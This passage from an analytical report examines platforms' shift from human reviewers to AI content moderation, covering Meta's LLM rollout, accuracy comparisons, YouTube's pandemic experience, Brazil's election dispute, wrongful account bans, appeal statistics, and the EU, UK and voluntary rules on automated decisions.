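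D doesn't show which decisions improved, so people still have to check the posts whose outcomes changed. A fixed set of posts also won't contain insults that came into use after the platform compiled the set. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on fresh posts too. If results on the fixed posts stay the same while errors on fresh posts increase, the content has probably changed rather than the model.

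*Test Before You Deploy* proposes blocking an update that fails such tests until someone has reviewed it. This works only if the provider lets customers keep using the old version during the review, which Perspective did not allow.

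## Whether models can replace human reviewers

A platform that tests each update on fresh posts needs people to label those posts. Many of the people who know the platform's rules well enough to do this are reviewers, and in 2026 Meta was giving much of its reviewers' work to language models.

The case for replacing human reviewers with models has four premises: users upload more than people can check, models make fewer mistakes than reviewers, reviewing harms the people who do it, and models cost less. The premise about mistakes matters most. If models are less accurate than people, a platform that replaces its reviewers saves money and protects its staff from harm, but exposes its users to more wrong decisions.

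### Meta's programme

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems throughout its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supplied reviewers. Meta said it would deploy the systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with more than 60% fewer mistakes. In a broader test, AI that detects fake shops reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

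By June, LLMs had taken over more than half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta planned to have AI handle nine in ten requests by the end of the year. Summaries of the report disagree about when LLMs took over the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says it was in 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary that mentions four informed sources, says it was in 2026.

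The half of review requests that LLMs took over made up less than half of all decisions, because older software already settled many cases without a person. The requests therefore included cases that this software couldn't classify confidently. The published figures don't show whether LLMs took over a representative sample of the requests or the easiest half.

Meta says people will still design, train and evaluate the systems. Its examples of decisions that people will keep making are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to 凤凰网科技, people have usually handled users' appeals, but Meta's examples don't include appeals over a single deleted post.

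### More posts than people can check

Meta has thousands of reviewers, but they can't check all of the billions of new items it receives each day. If 15,000 reviewers each judged 800 items a day, they would get through 12 million, which is 0.4% of three billion.

But this justifies using software only to find suspicious posts. A cascade can reduce billions of items to few enough for people to still make the final decision. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company's reviewers cleared millions of videos that its software had flagged every quarter.

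The volume of content is a better argument for replacing reviewers when it rises suddenly. A company can't hire hundreds of Tamil speakers on the day a riot begins, but it can run more copies of a model, and Meta says its new systems can add capacity in any language as needed. This is a good reason to let a model act first in an emergency and have people check its decisions afterwards, but a weaker reason to let it decide ordinary cases, since a company can plan its staffing for those.

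### Fewer mistakes

Meta's claims about accuracy became broader within about a year. In May 2025, it wrote that LLMs were beginning to exceed human performance "for select policy areas", as the public radio station WYSU (2025) reported. By June 2026, it said that LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Meta gave these figures without the sample size, the categories, the languages or the severity of the mistakes. It also didn't explain what counts as an error, so the two figures may partly measure the same thing. Suppose reviewers catch 700 of 1,000 violating posts and models catch 770, or 10% more, and each group also removes 240 harmless posts. If errors include missed violations, the reviewers make 540 (300 + 240) and the models make 470 (230 + 240), or 13% fewer. Both of Meta's claims would be true, but the models would remove as many harmless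 posts as the reviewers.

An average can also improve while results for one category get worse, as in this invented test of 10,000 decisions.

| | Decisions | Reviewers' errors | Models' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 8,000 | 800 | 640 |
| Threats and hate speech | 2,000 | 200 | 230 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

The models again make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers overall, but 15% more on threats and hate speech. A simple error count also gives a missed death threat the same weight as a wrongly hidden joke.

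Meta employees gave the Financial Times a less favourable account. One said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta also faced internal criticism that it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which it rejects. The complaint about harmless posts is compatible with Meta's averages, since a system can make 13% fewer mistakes and still make many. The complaint about measurement is more serious because, if it is right, the averages are unreliable.

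### The brand-safety comparison

Independent researchers can't repeat Meta's tests, but one published study compares models with professional reviewers on the same videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) is about brand safety, which means keeping adverts away from content that advertisers want to avoid. The team works at Zefr, a brand safety company.

The researchers collected 1,500 videos in about a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Each of three categories had 500 videos: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid by law. Reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. Six models received the same portion as video or still frames, along with a transcript and any accompanying text. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video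 featured alcohol, and a single "yes" put the video in the category.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
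| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the relevant videos than human reviewers did, but judging from the published rates, it also wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 videos that didn't belong in their category, compared with about 16 for the reviewers. GPT-4o had the opposite weakness, missing 36% of the videos about death, injury and conflict. The models also did worse in languages other than English.

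The comparison favours people, because their labels were the standard for judging the models. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' verdicts, and the reviewers' score is how often the colleague agreed. The colleague overruled some verdicts. In one case, all six models had correctly flagged a video featuring Dexter, a fictional serial killer, but the reviewer had passed it.

The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, and had no training for this task. Meta's newer models learned from its reviewers' past decisions, and its contractors may be less accurate than Zefr's professionals, so Meta's claim and this result could both be true. The study is good evidence that well-supervised people were more accurate than the models of early 2025, but weak evidence about whether they are more accurate than current models.

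### Reviewers' working conditions

Reviewers may spend their working days looking at abuse and gore, often for little pay, and EFF calls the effects on their mental health devastating. A 2023 Time magazine investigation, cited in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content used to train an earlier ChatGPT model.

Replacing reviewers moves some of the harm to the people who label training data, but it probably reduces the total. If people label 10,000 violent videos, and the resulting model judges a million that reviewers would otherwise have watched, people watch 99% fewer violent videos. Meta includes repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work it considers better suited to technology, which fits this argument. The argument gives little support for automating decisions about spam or mild insults, which harm reviewers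 much less.

Losing the job is not clearly better for reviewers than doing it. According to RMIT, Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators unemployed. Instead of replacing reviewers, a company could raise their pay, limit their hours on disturbing material and blur images by default. These measures would cost more than a model, so a company that cites its reviewers' welfare as a reason to replace them may also be trying to save money.

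### Who saves and who pays

In the brand-safety test, human review cost about 65 cents per video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than 4 cents. The Financial Times reported that replacing reviewers could save Meta billions of dollars a year, and its sources saw this mainly as a way to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta disputes this and says its reason is quality.

Whether a cheaper model saves money overall depends on how much its extra mistakes cost. Based on the published rates, Gemini 2.0 Flash made about 170 mistakes in the brand-safety test and the human reviewers made about 40. The model was $918 cheaper and made roughly 130 more mistakes, so it saved about $7 for each extra mistake. An advertiser may lose less than that when a mistake keeps its advert off a suitable video, but a shopkeeper will lose far more if a mistake removes the account that brings in most of her customers,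 and the platform doesn't bear that loss.

This objection fails if a model makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and its mistakes are no more serious. The cost argument therefore depends on the claim that models are more accurate, and that claim has to be tested on the decisions where a mistake does the most damage.

### YouTube without its reviewers

The pandemic was a rough test of reviewing content with fewer people. After YouTube sent many of its reviewers home in March 2020, it let software remove many videos that no person had reviewed. Acting only on the videos that the remaining reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos up. YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

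The table combines removal figures from Tubefilter (2020) with appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* (2020). The last column comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
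| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube received 159,000 more appeals than in the first and reinstated 120,000 more videos, which is consistent with about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeding.

The 1.4% doesn't measure the error rate, because owners appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube had also largely stopped giving strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos that software removed without human review, so owners had less reason to appeal. Reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter, so the true number of mistakes could have been much higher than 161,000.

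Some of the extra mistakes came from YouTube's choice to remove more doubtful videos, not from the loss of reviewers alone. The episode still shows that YouTube had relied on reviewers to sort the videos that software flagged but couldn't classify reliably. Without them, it had to leave such videos up or remove many harmless ones. The classifiers of 2020 couldn't do the reviewers' job, but an LLM that judged those videos well could.

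In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", and the company was bringing more reviewers back. Facebook and Instagram provide no comparable record, because appeals are one way for a platform to count its mistakes and, as EFF found, users' ability to appeal was seriously limited during the pandemic.

EFF argued in 2020 that the emergency automation should be temporary, and concluded in 2026 that automated review had become permanent. Mohan's assessment also changed. According to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* (2025), Mohan, by then chief executive, told Time in December 2025 that AI was helping YouTube enforce its rules more precisely. At the time, creators were reporting every day that their channels had been wrongly terminated.

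YouTube terminated 12 million channels in 2025 but didn't disclose how many it restored, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube said it had upheld the "vast majority" of terminations on appeal and reversed "a handful" of incorrect ones. A 1% error rate would mean 120,000 wrongly terminated channels, though many of the 12 million were probably spam accounts whose owners had no grounds for appeal.

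YouTube still has people handle nuanced cases and train its systems. "It will always be a team effort," a company representative says in PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. TikTok also leaves uncertain cases to moderators. Meta's plan goes further, with LLMs taking over requests that used to go to people.

### Finding the right answer without reviewers

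According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Such a model can be more accurate than the individual reviewers if they tend to make mistakes on different posts. If five reviewers each misjudge one post in ten, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on fewer than one in 100. A model that learns the usual verdict benefits in a similar way. It will still copy any mistake that most reviewers make, such as misreading a dialect.

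A greater difficulty is that replacing reviewers shrinks the supply of new human verdicts while slang, events and policies keep changing. YouTube has called human review "necessary to train" its systems and also uses reviewers' verdicts to check them.

A company could ask another model to do the checking. Let e₁ be the error rate of the model under test, e₂ the checker's error rate, and b the share of posts that both get wrong. If every verdict is either "violating" or "not violating", the two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

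measured error = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Suppose one model checks another, and each is wrong on 10% of posts. The measured error is the share of posts on which they disagree. If they make mostly the same mistakes and are both wrong on 8% of posts, the measured error is only 4%, less than half the true rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong on 1% of posts and the measured error is 18%. A company that chose a checker because it usually agreed with the main model would get excellent test results but learn little about the main model's mistakes.

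People could provide independent labels without reviewing every case. A company needs about 1,800 labelled posts to estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point. Separate estimates for 20 policies in each of 50 languages would require 1.8 million posts. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take 15,000 hours, or about a month's work for 100 people. Difficult posts would need several reviewers, and measuring how many rare violations the model missed would require much larger samples.

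This objection supports keeping a smaller group of skilled reviewers, not the whole existing workforce. RMIT cites a report in the Economist that job advertisements for annotators with doctorates are now fairly common. But companies may lose the experts they need. In Checkstep's *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a former colleague of Meta's safety staff writes that in mid-2026 Meta laid off people with more than ten years' experience, and argues that more automation can't provide the missing oversight. Checkstep itself sells moderation services.

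Outside bodies can give independent verdicts on some moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between people in the EU and six social media platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. These verdicts can expose mistakes that a platform's own reviewers and models share, but they can't provide an overall error rate because the centre considers only decisions that someone challenges.

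### The same mistake everywhere

Two systems with the same average error rate can harm a particular group to very different degrees. Suppose 10,000 people quote threats they have received. The policy allows this, but one reviewer in five would misread such a post and remove it. If the platform distributes the posts among many reviewers, about 2,000 people lose their posts.

Now suppose the platform uses one model that misjudges one in five kinds of post and treats all posts of the same kind alike. It has an 80% chance of keeping all 10,000 posts and a 20% chance of removing them all, so the average number removed is again 2,000. The last row of the table shows what happens if everyone who loses a post appeals to a person, who also has a one-in-five chance of misreading it.

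| | Many reviewers | One model, if it is right | One model, if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Still removed after appeals to a person | 400 | 0 | 2,000 |

If the same model hears the appeals, it will probably repeat its mistake, and all 10,000 posts will stay down.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes because they share instructions and training. The effect of this overlap can be calculated from ρ, the correlation between errors on different posts, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For n posts, each with a probability p of error, the standard deviation of the share wrongly removed is

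√[p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

With p = 0.2 and n = 10,000, this is 0.4 percentage points when ρ is 0, about 13 points when ρ is 0.1, and 40 points when ρ is 1. Even a modest correlation between reviewers' mistakes therefore makes the outcome much less predictable. Employing many reviewers reduces the risk of a mass error only if they don't all misunderstand the policy in the same way.

Using models from several companies may not help much. In the study by Levi and colleagues, all six models, from three developers, misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content. All six also failed to label a video as children's content when it showed someone in a furry costume telling a children's story.

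If many platforms make the same mistakes, people may have nowhere to post what the models misread. In a 2025 declaration quoted by EFF, human rights experts from the United Nations and three regional organisations warned that AI review risks "homogenisation of expression".

Supporters of replacement can reply that consistency is fairer. With many reviewers, 2,000 people lose posts just like the 8,000 that stay up, depending on who reviewed them. A shared mistake may also be easier to correct. Engineers can add one sentence to the model's policy and rerun the model on all 10,000 posts, which is faster than explaining a rule to thousands of reviewers.

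But someone has to notice the mistake first. When reviewers disagree about similar posts, supervisors can see that a rule is unclear. If a model removes every such post, supervisors don't see that disagreement, and a high confidence score can keep the posts out of the queue for human review. A platform can look for these mistakes by having people review a random sample of the model's decisions, including confident ones, without seeing what the model decided. If it sampled 100 of the 10,000 removed posts, the reviewers in this example would want to keep about 80.

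## Wrongful removals, appeals and legal duties

A platform can estimate how often its model is wrong by checking a random sample of removals, but this won't restore any particular person's account. Whether an account is restored depends on what the platform did after the model's decision and on whether anyone will look at the case again.

A nurse might post a photo of a surgical wound, with the patient's permission, to teach students how to dress it. If a classifier labels the photo as violence, the classification is wrong. If the policy requires only a warning screen on surgical photos but the software closes the nurse's account, the action is wrong, even if the classifier recognised the photo correctly. If the nurse appeals and the platform confirms the closure without looking at the photo again, the error goes uncorrected. Better training data can fix the classification, but it won't fix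 a rule that closes accounts too readily or an appeals process that doesn't re-examine the photo.

### Brazil's presidential runoff

People often blame "AI moderation" for mistakes that other software made. In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, Wallace (2026) describes three cases from autumn 2026 in which campaigners lost reach or accounts shortly before a vote. The largest was in Brazil, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on October 25. On October 10, Lula's campaign went to the Superior Electoral Court and accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro. The campaign and its supporters complained about several systems, only some of which judge content.

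| Problem | System apparently responsible | Does it judge content? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" appeared as "future president" | Automatic translation | No |
| View counts froze on Instagram videos | A display fault in more than 100 countries | No |
| Lula's accounts couldn't boost some posts | Advertising and account restrictions | Unclear |
| Meta's chatbot refused far more images supporting Lula than Bolsonaro | A filter on users' requests | Yes |
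| Groups supporting Lula faced accusations of terrorism | Probably a classifier | Probably |

The translation error reversed the meaning of an insult, perhaps because the Portuguese *presidiário* (prisoner) looks much like *presidente*. The error misled readers but did not lead to any removals.

The chatbot's refusals were content decisions, and they were very uneven. According to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*, Meta's own data showed that the chatbot had refused 98.1% of requests for images supporting Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Bolsonaro. Meta's explanation, reported by Savarese (2026) in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, was that a loophole involving first names combined with candidates' electoral numbers had let users make images of Bolsonaro for a day longer than images of Lula.

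Meta blamed the other problems on global technical faults, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations. Oliveira (2026) reports in *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições* that a group was accused of terrorism, which none of these causes obviously explains. Savarese notes that Meta also didn't address why its software had recommended Bolsonaro's channels to users, which the court had ruled illegal.

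Brazil's electoral prosecutors doubted the technical explanation because the errors differed between the candidates. This difference is evidence of unequal treatment but not of a motive. If engineers close a loophole for one candidate's name a day before the other's, they have treated the two unequally, whatever they intended. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo obtained internal messages that fit this reading. In them, Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted, while its engineers insisted that system failures had caused the restrictions.

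#### The court's orders

On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. It found Meta's first response insufficient, and on October 19 it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had complied. If Meta failed, the daily fine would double, according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026). Meta then listed 17 measures. In one, it promised that a person would check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, as Savarese (2026) reports in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*.

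Lula won the runoff. On November 10, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.3 million) for how it had handled the court's orders, charging 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million a day for six. ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026) reports that the judges said there was no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the result. Macia reports that Meta had answered late and incompletely, replaced the court's deadlines with its own and submitted reports in English. The judges kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms secret, so outsiders still can't check whether its explanation is right.

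#### Blocks without reasons

Federal prosecutors pursued a broader complaint about ordinary users. Meta admitted that it had automatically blocked 206,910 items between October 1 and 5, around the first round of voting. The prosecutors found that many of these blocks came with no individual justification and that some cited terrorism or child sexual exploitation, according to *#MetaAssumeEsseBO* (2026) by CTRL+Z, one of the groups that complained to them. The prosecutors called Meta's answers generic and insufficient, according to Martins's *On Eve of Vote, Brazil’s Federal Prosecution Office Demands Answers from Meta* (2026).

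On October 21, they sued, citing more than 1,000 cases of disproportionate moderation and asking for human review of the decisions, with a fine of 500,000 reais per account if Meta doesn't comply, according to Nery (2026), in *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*. The case count isn't an error rate, because a block without a stated reason may still be correct and people who never complained aren't counted.

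Meta also missed violations. Researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro found at least 1,613 irregular political adverts on its platforms between July and September, with 171 million views in total. Brazil allows only parties, candidates and coalitions to buy election adverts.

### No Kings and a Florida candidate

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Donald Trump, lost its Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on October 17, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was offline for around 90 minutes, and organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., according to Legum (2026) in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*.

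Meta gave two explanations. That evening, its spokesman Andy Stone said very frequent posting, sharing or commenting could trigger automated systems. The organisers replied that they had shared only a handful of updates and some livestreams, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*. The next day, Stone said security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool read about four times as fast as a person would, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). Stone said the bursts of requests looked like "automated bot traffic" and apologised for the error, according to Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

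If the second explanation is right, no content classifier was involved, and the security system may have classified the traffic correctly, since a program was reading the pages. Taking the coalition's public page offline was still wrong, because Meta could have slowed or blocked the tool instead.

The campaign group Common Cause called the suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship". Critics had reason to be suspicious when Meta changed its explanation, although engineers often need a day to find the cause of a fault. The second explanation, that a tool read pages too fast, also covers only the suspension of the coalition's own account. It wouldn't explain the reports No Kings had received that other people's posts about the protests and early voting were inaccessible or restricted.

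Ten days later, Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, lost an Instagram page for Latino voters during a rally. Meta again blamed an automated error. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that the notice cited Meta's rules on "account integrity". This suggests a check on the account rather than on its posts about the rally, though a notice doesn't identify the software that applied the rule. The page was back early the next morning. The notice had given Nixon until April 25, 2027, to appeal, but the long deadline didn't help her because the election was a week away.

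Campaigns like these can get the attention of reporters, and in Brazil of a court. Most people who lose an account can't.

### Mistaken bans

In June 2025, users complained of mass suspensions that hit thousands of Facebook groups, after similar complaints about individual accounts. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed that the company knew of the problem (Perez, 2025, *Facebook Group admins complain of mass bans*).

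*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises later cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion and accused her of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

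Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, a classifier could have labelled it correctly and Meta would still have punished the victim of the hack. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

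Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts responded that the company's new tools make fewer mistakes than people do, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a fair defence of the new classifiers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about appeals. Hanson's loss would have been much smaller if someone had reversed the ban within a day, whichever tool had imposed it.

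Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, made a similar criticism after a local news page lost its account. He wrote that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal, or find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Meta said it would respond in two months, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

### A photograph for the doctor

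Depending on the person, the same classification error can mean losing one post or almost everything they keep online. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark. In February 2021, he photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. The photos were new, so hash matching couldn't have flagged them.

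Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, family photos and phone number. Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his data. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

Human review didn't prevent the mistake. A Google reviewer looked at the photos after the software flagged them, and Google later said its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness. The medical consultation was the decisive evidence, but the photos alone didn't show it. A second reviewer with the same photos and no explanation from Mark might well have agreed with the first.

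Demanding more certainty before reporting anyone would not easily solve this problem, because missing real abuse can leave a child in danger and US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material once they know of it. But the law didn't require Google to keep the account closed after the police had cleared its owner. A company can report a suspicious photo on moderate evidence and wait for much stronger evidence before it permanently deletes someone's data.

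As with removing posts, the threshold should rise with the harm a mistake would do. Suppose hiding a post by mistake is as bad as leaving a violating one up, and deleting the account by mistake is 99 times as bad. The company should then hide the post at a 50% probability of a violation but delete the account only at 99%.

A false accusation can cause serious losses even without a police investigation. Conte, a Canadian history teacher, lost 15 years of photos, business contacts and creative work when Meta accused her of child exploitation. She tried paying to verify her mother's account in the hope of reaching a human. Meta restored Conte's account and apologised after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, according to *Meta AI Wrongly Accuses Teacher Of Child Exploitation*.

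### Why successful appeals understate error

Platforms often cite the small number of removals they reverse as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong. A fifth of the wronged users appeal, and half of those win. The platform restores 100 posts, so the share it overturns is

overturned share = error rate × share of wronged users who appeal × share of those who win

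= 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01

Now suppose another 180 people appeal against correct removals, and all lose. The platform could describe the same 10,000 decisions in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Removals overturned on appeal | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 100 / 380 | 26% |

The share of removals overturned on appeal can fall without any improvement in accuracy. If the platform hides the appeal button and only one wronged user in 20 finds it, the share drops from 1% to 0.25%. It also drops if the platform uses the model that made the mistakes to review the appeals, because fewer wronged users win.

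People have many reasons not to appeal. A post about a rally is worthless the next day, and someone accused of child exploitation may be too frightened to appeal. Others may never find out that the platform has demoted their post.

Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't know how many of the people who didn't complain were wronged. Collecting complaints can reveal a pattern worth investigating, but not how common it is. For example, EFF gathered close to 100 examples of platforms taking down posts about abortion, according to Fortune (2025), but these don't show how often such removals happen. Relabelling a random sample of removals, as Meta does to estimate precision, avoids this problem because the sample includes removals that nobody complained about.

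### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users several rights when a platform restricts their content, including the right to a statement of reasons under Article 17. In that statement, the platform must disclose whether it used software to detect the content or make the decision. In the 180 days described earlier, about 1.6 billion statements were for fully automated decisions, though most statements concern product listings.

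Article 15 requires platforms to publish a yearly report on their content review. The report must include indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must report more often and give accuracy by language. The platform in the example could report an error rate of 1% or 10%, depending on how it counted errors.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to appeal free of charge. The platform must decide each appeal under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but the body's decisions don't bind the platform.

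The words "not solely" leave room for argument. A reviewer who spends five seconds confirming a model's recommendation is technically involved, but may add nothing. Users also need a way to supply the facts that the first decision lacked. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain their side or provide evidence when they appealed. Meta denied breaking the law. If Mark had lived in the EU, his appeal would have had to involve a person, but without seeing the nurse's request, that person might have repeated the mistake.

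The rules may also not cover cases like the No Kings suspension. They apply to restrictions imposed because information a user provided is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A platform could argue that they don't apply to an account suspended for reading pages too quickly, since the suspension wasn't based on the user's posts. Small companies are exempt from the duties on appeals and annual reports.

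### British rules on detection

EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to requiring detection. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, recommends in its codes of practice that many services at risk of hosting child sexual abuse images use hash matching to find known ones. Companies may use another method if it meets the same legal duty. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed extending detection to other material, including new abuse images and terrorist content, where accurate enough technology exists.

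That condition matters because a duty to detect gives companies a reason to lower their thresholds. A regulator can fine a company for missing illegal content, while a user who loses a harmless post seldom has the means to sue. To counter this, the Act requires companies to consider freedom of expression and to explain in their terms how they use proactive technology. Companies must also let users complain if such technology removes their content in a way the terms don't allow. But the Act has no equivalent of the EU rule that software alone may not decide an appeal.

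The codes' recommendations on proactive technology apply to content communicated publicly. Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited technology to look for child sexual abuse material in private messages. Accuracy is especially important there, as Mark's photos show, because people send relatives and doctors pictures that they would never post publicly.

### The Santa Clara Principles

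Most countries have no comparable law, so campaigners also rely on voluntary standards. The best known are the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Companies that follow them publish the numbers of removals and appeals, notify users of each decision and the reason for it, and offer a meaningful appeal.

The principles are stricter than EU law on who hears an appeal. They call for a person or panel that took no part in the first decision and knows the language and culture of the post. Under the principles, users should also be able to add information, and companies should use automated removal only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process.

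Several large companies, including Facebook and Google, endorsed the 2018 version of the Santa Clara Principles, but nobody can enforce it. EFF, which helped write the principles, concluded in 2026 that automated review is permanent. That makes appeals more important, since for many users an appeal will be the first time a person sees their case.

### The cost of a person for every appeal

Platforms object that they can't have a person review every appeal. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told CBC that Meta, with more than three billion regular users, couldn't possibly hire enough people and that automation was the only way. Levy's argument is convincing for first decisions but less so for appeals, which are far fewer.

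Suppose a platform closes ten million accounts a year and a tenth of the owners appeal. If each appeal takes ten minutes, reviewers need about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff. A company like Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, could easily afford that. But spammers can use software to file appeals. If all ten million owners appealed, the company would need more than 1,000 people, most of them reviewing obvious spam.

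Waiting for a person can also prolong a mistake. Meta promised Brazil's candidates a human check within two hours, but the No Kings account was offline for about 90 minutes, so the same promise would not necessarily have restored it any sooner. Software can reverse an obvious error in seconds. If models make fewer mistakes than people, as Meta says, a human reviewer could sometimes make the result worse.

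These are good reasons to use software in appeals, but not to let it reject them without human review. A platform could have software reverse the clearest mistakes at once and send the other appeals to people, starting with those where a wrong decision would do the most damage. The EU rule would still require qualified staff to supervise the automatic reversals. Spam filters could limit bulk appeals, as long as wrongly banned people have another way to prove who they are.

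The platform can also make its mistakes easier to undo by suspending an account while it investigates and keeping the owner's data until a person has reviewed the appeal. Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information, after which even a successful complaint couldn't restore it.
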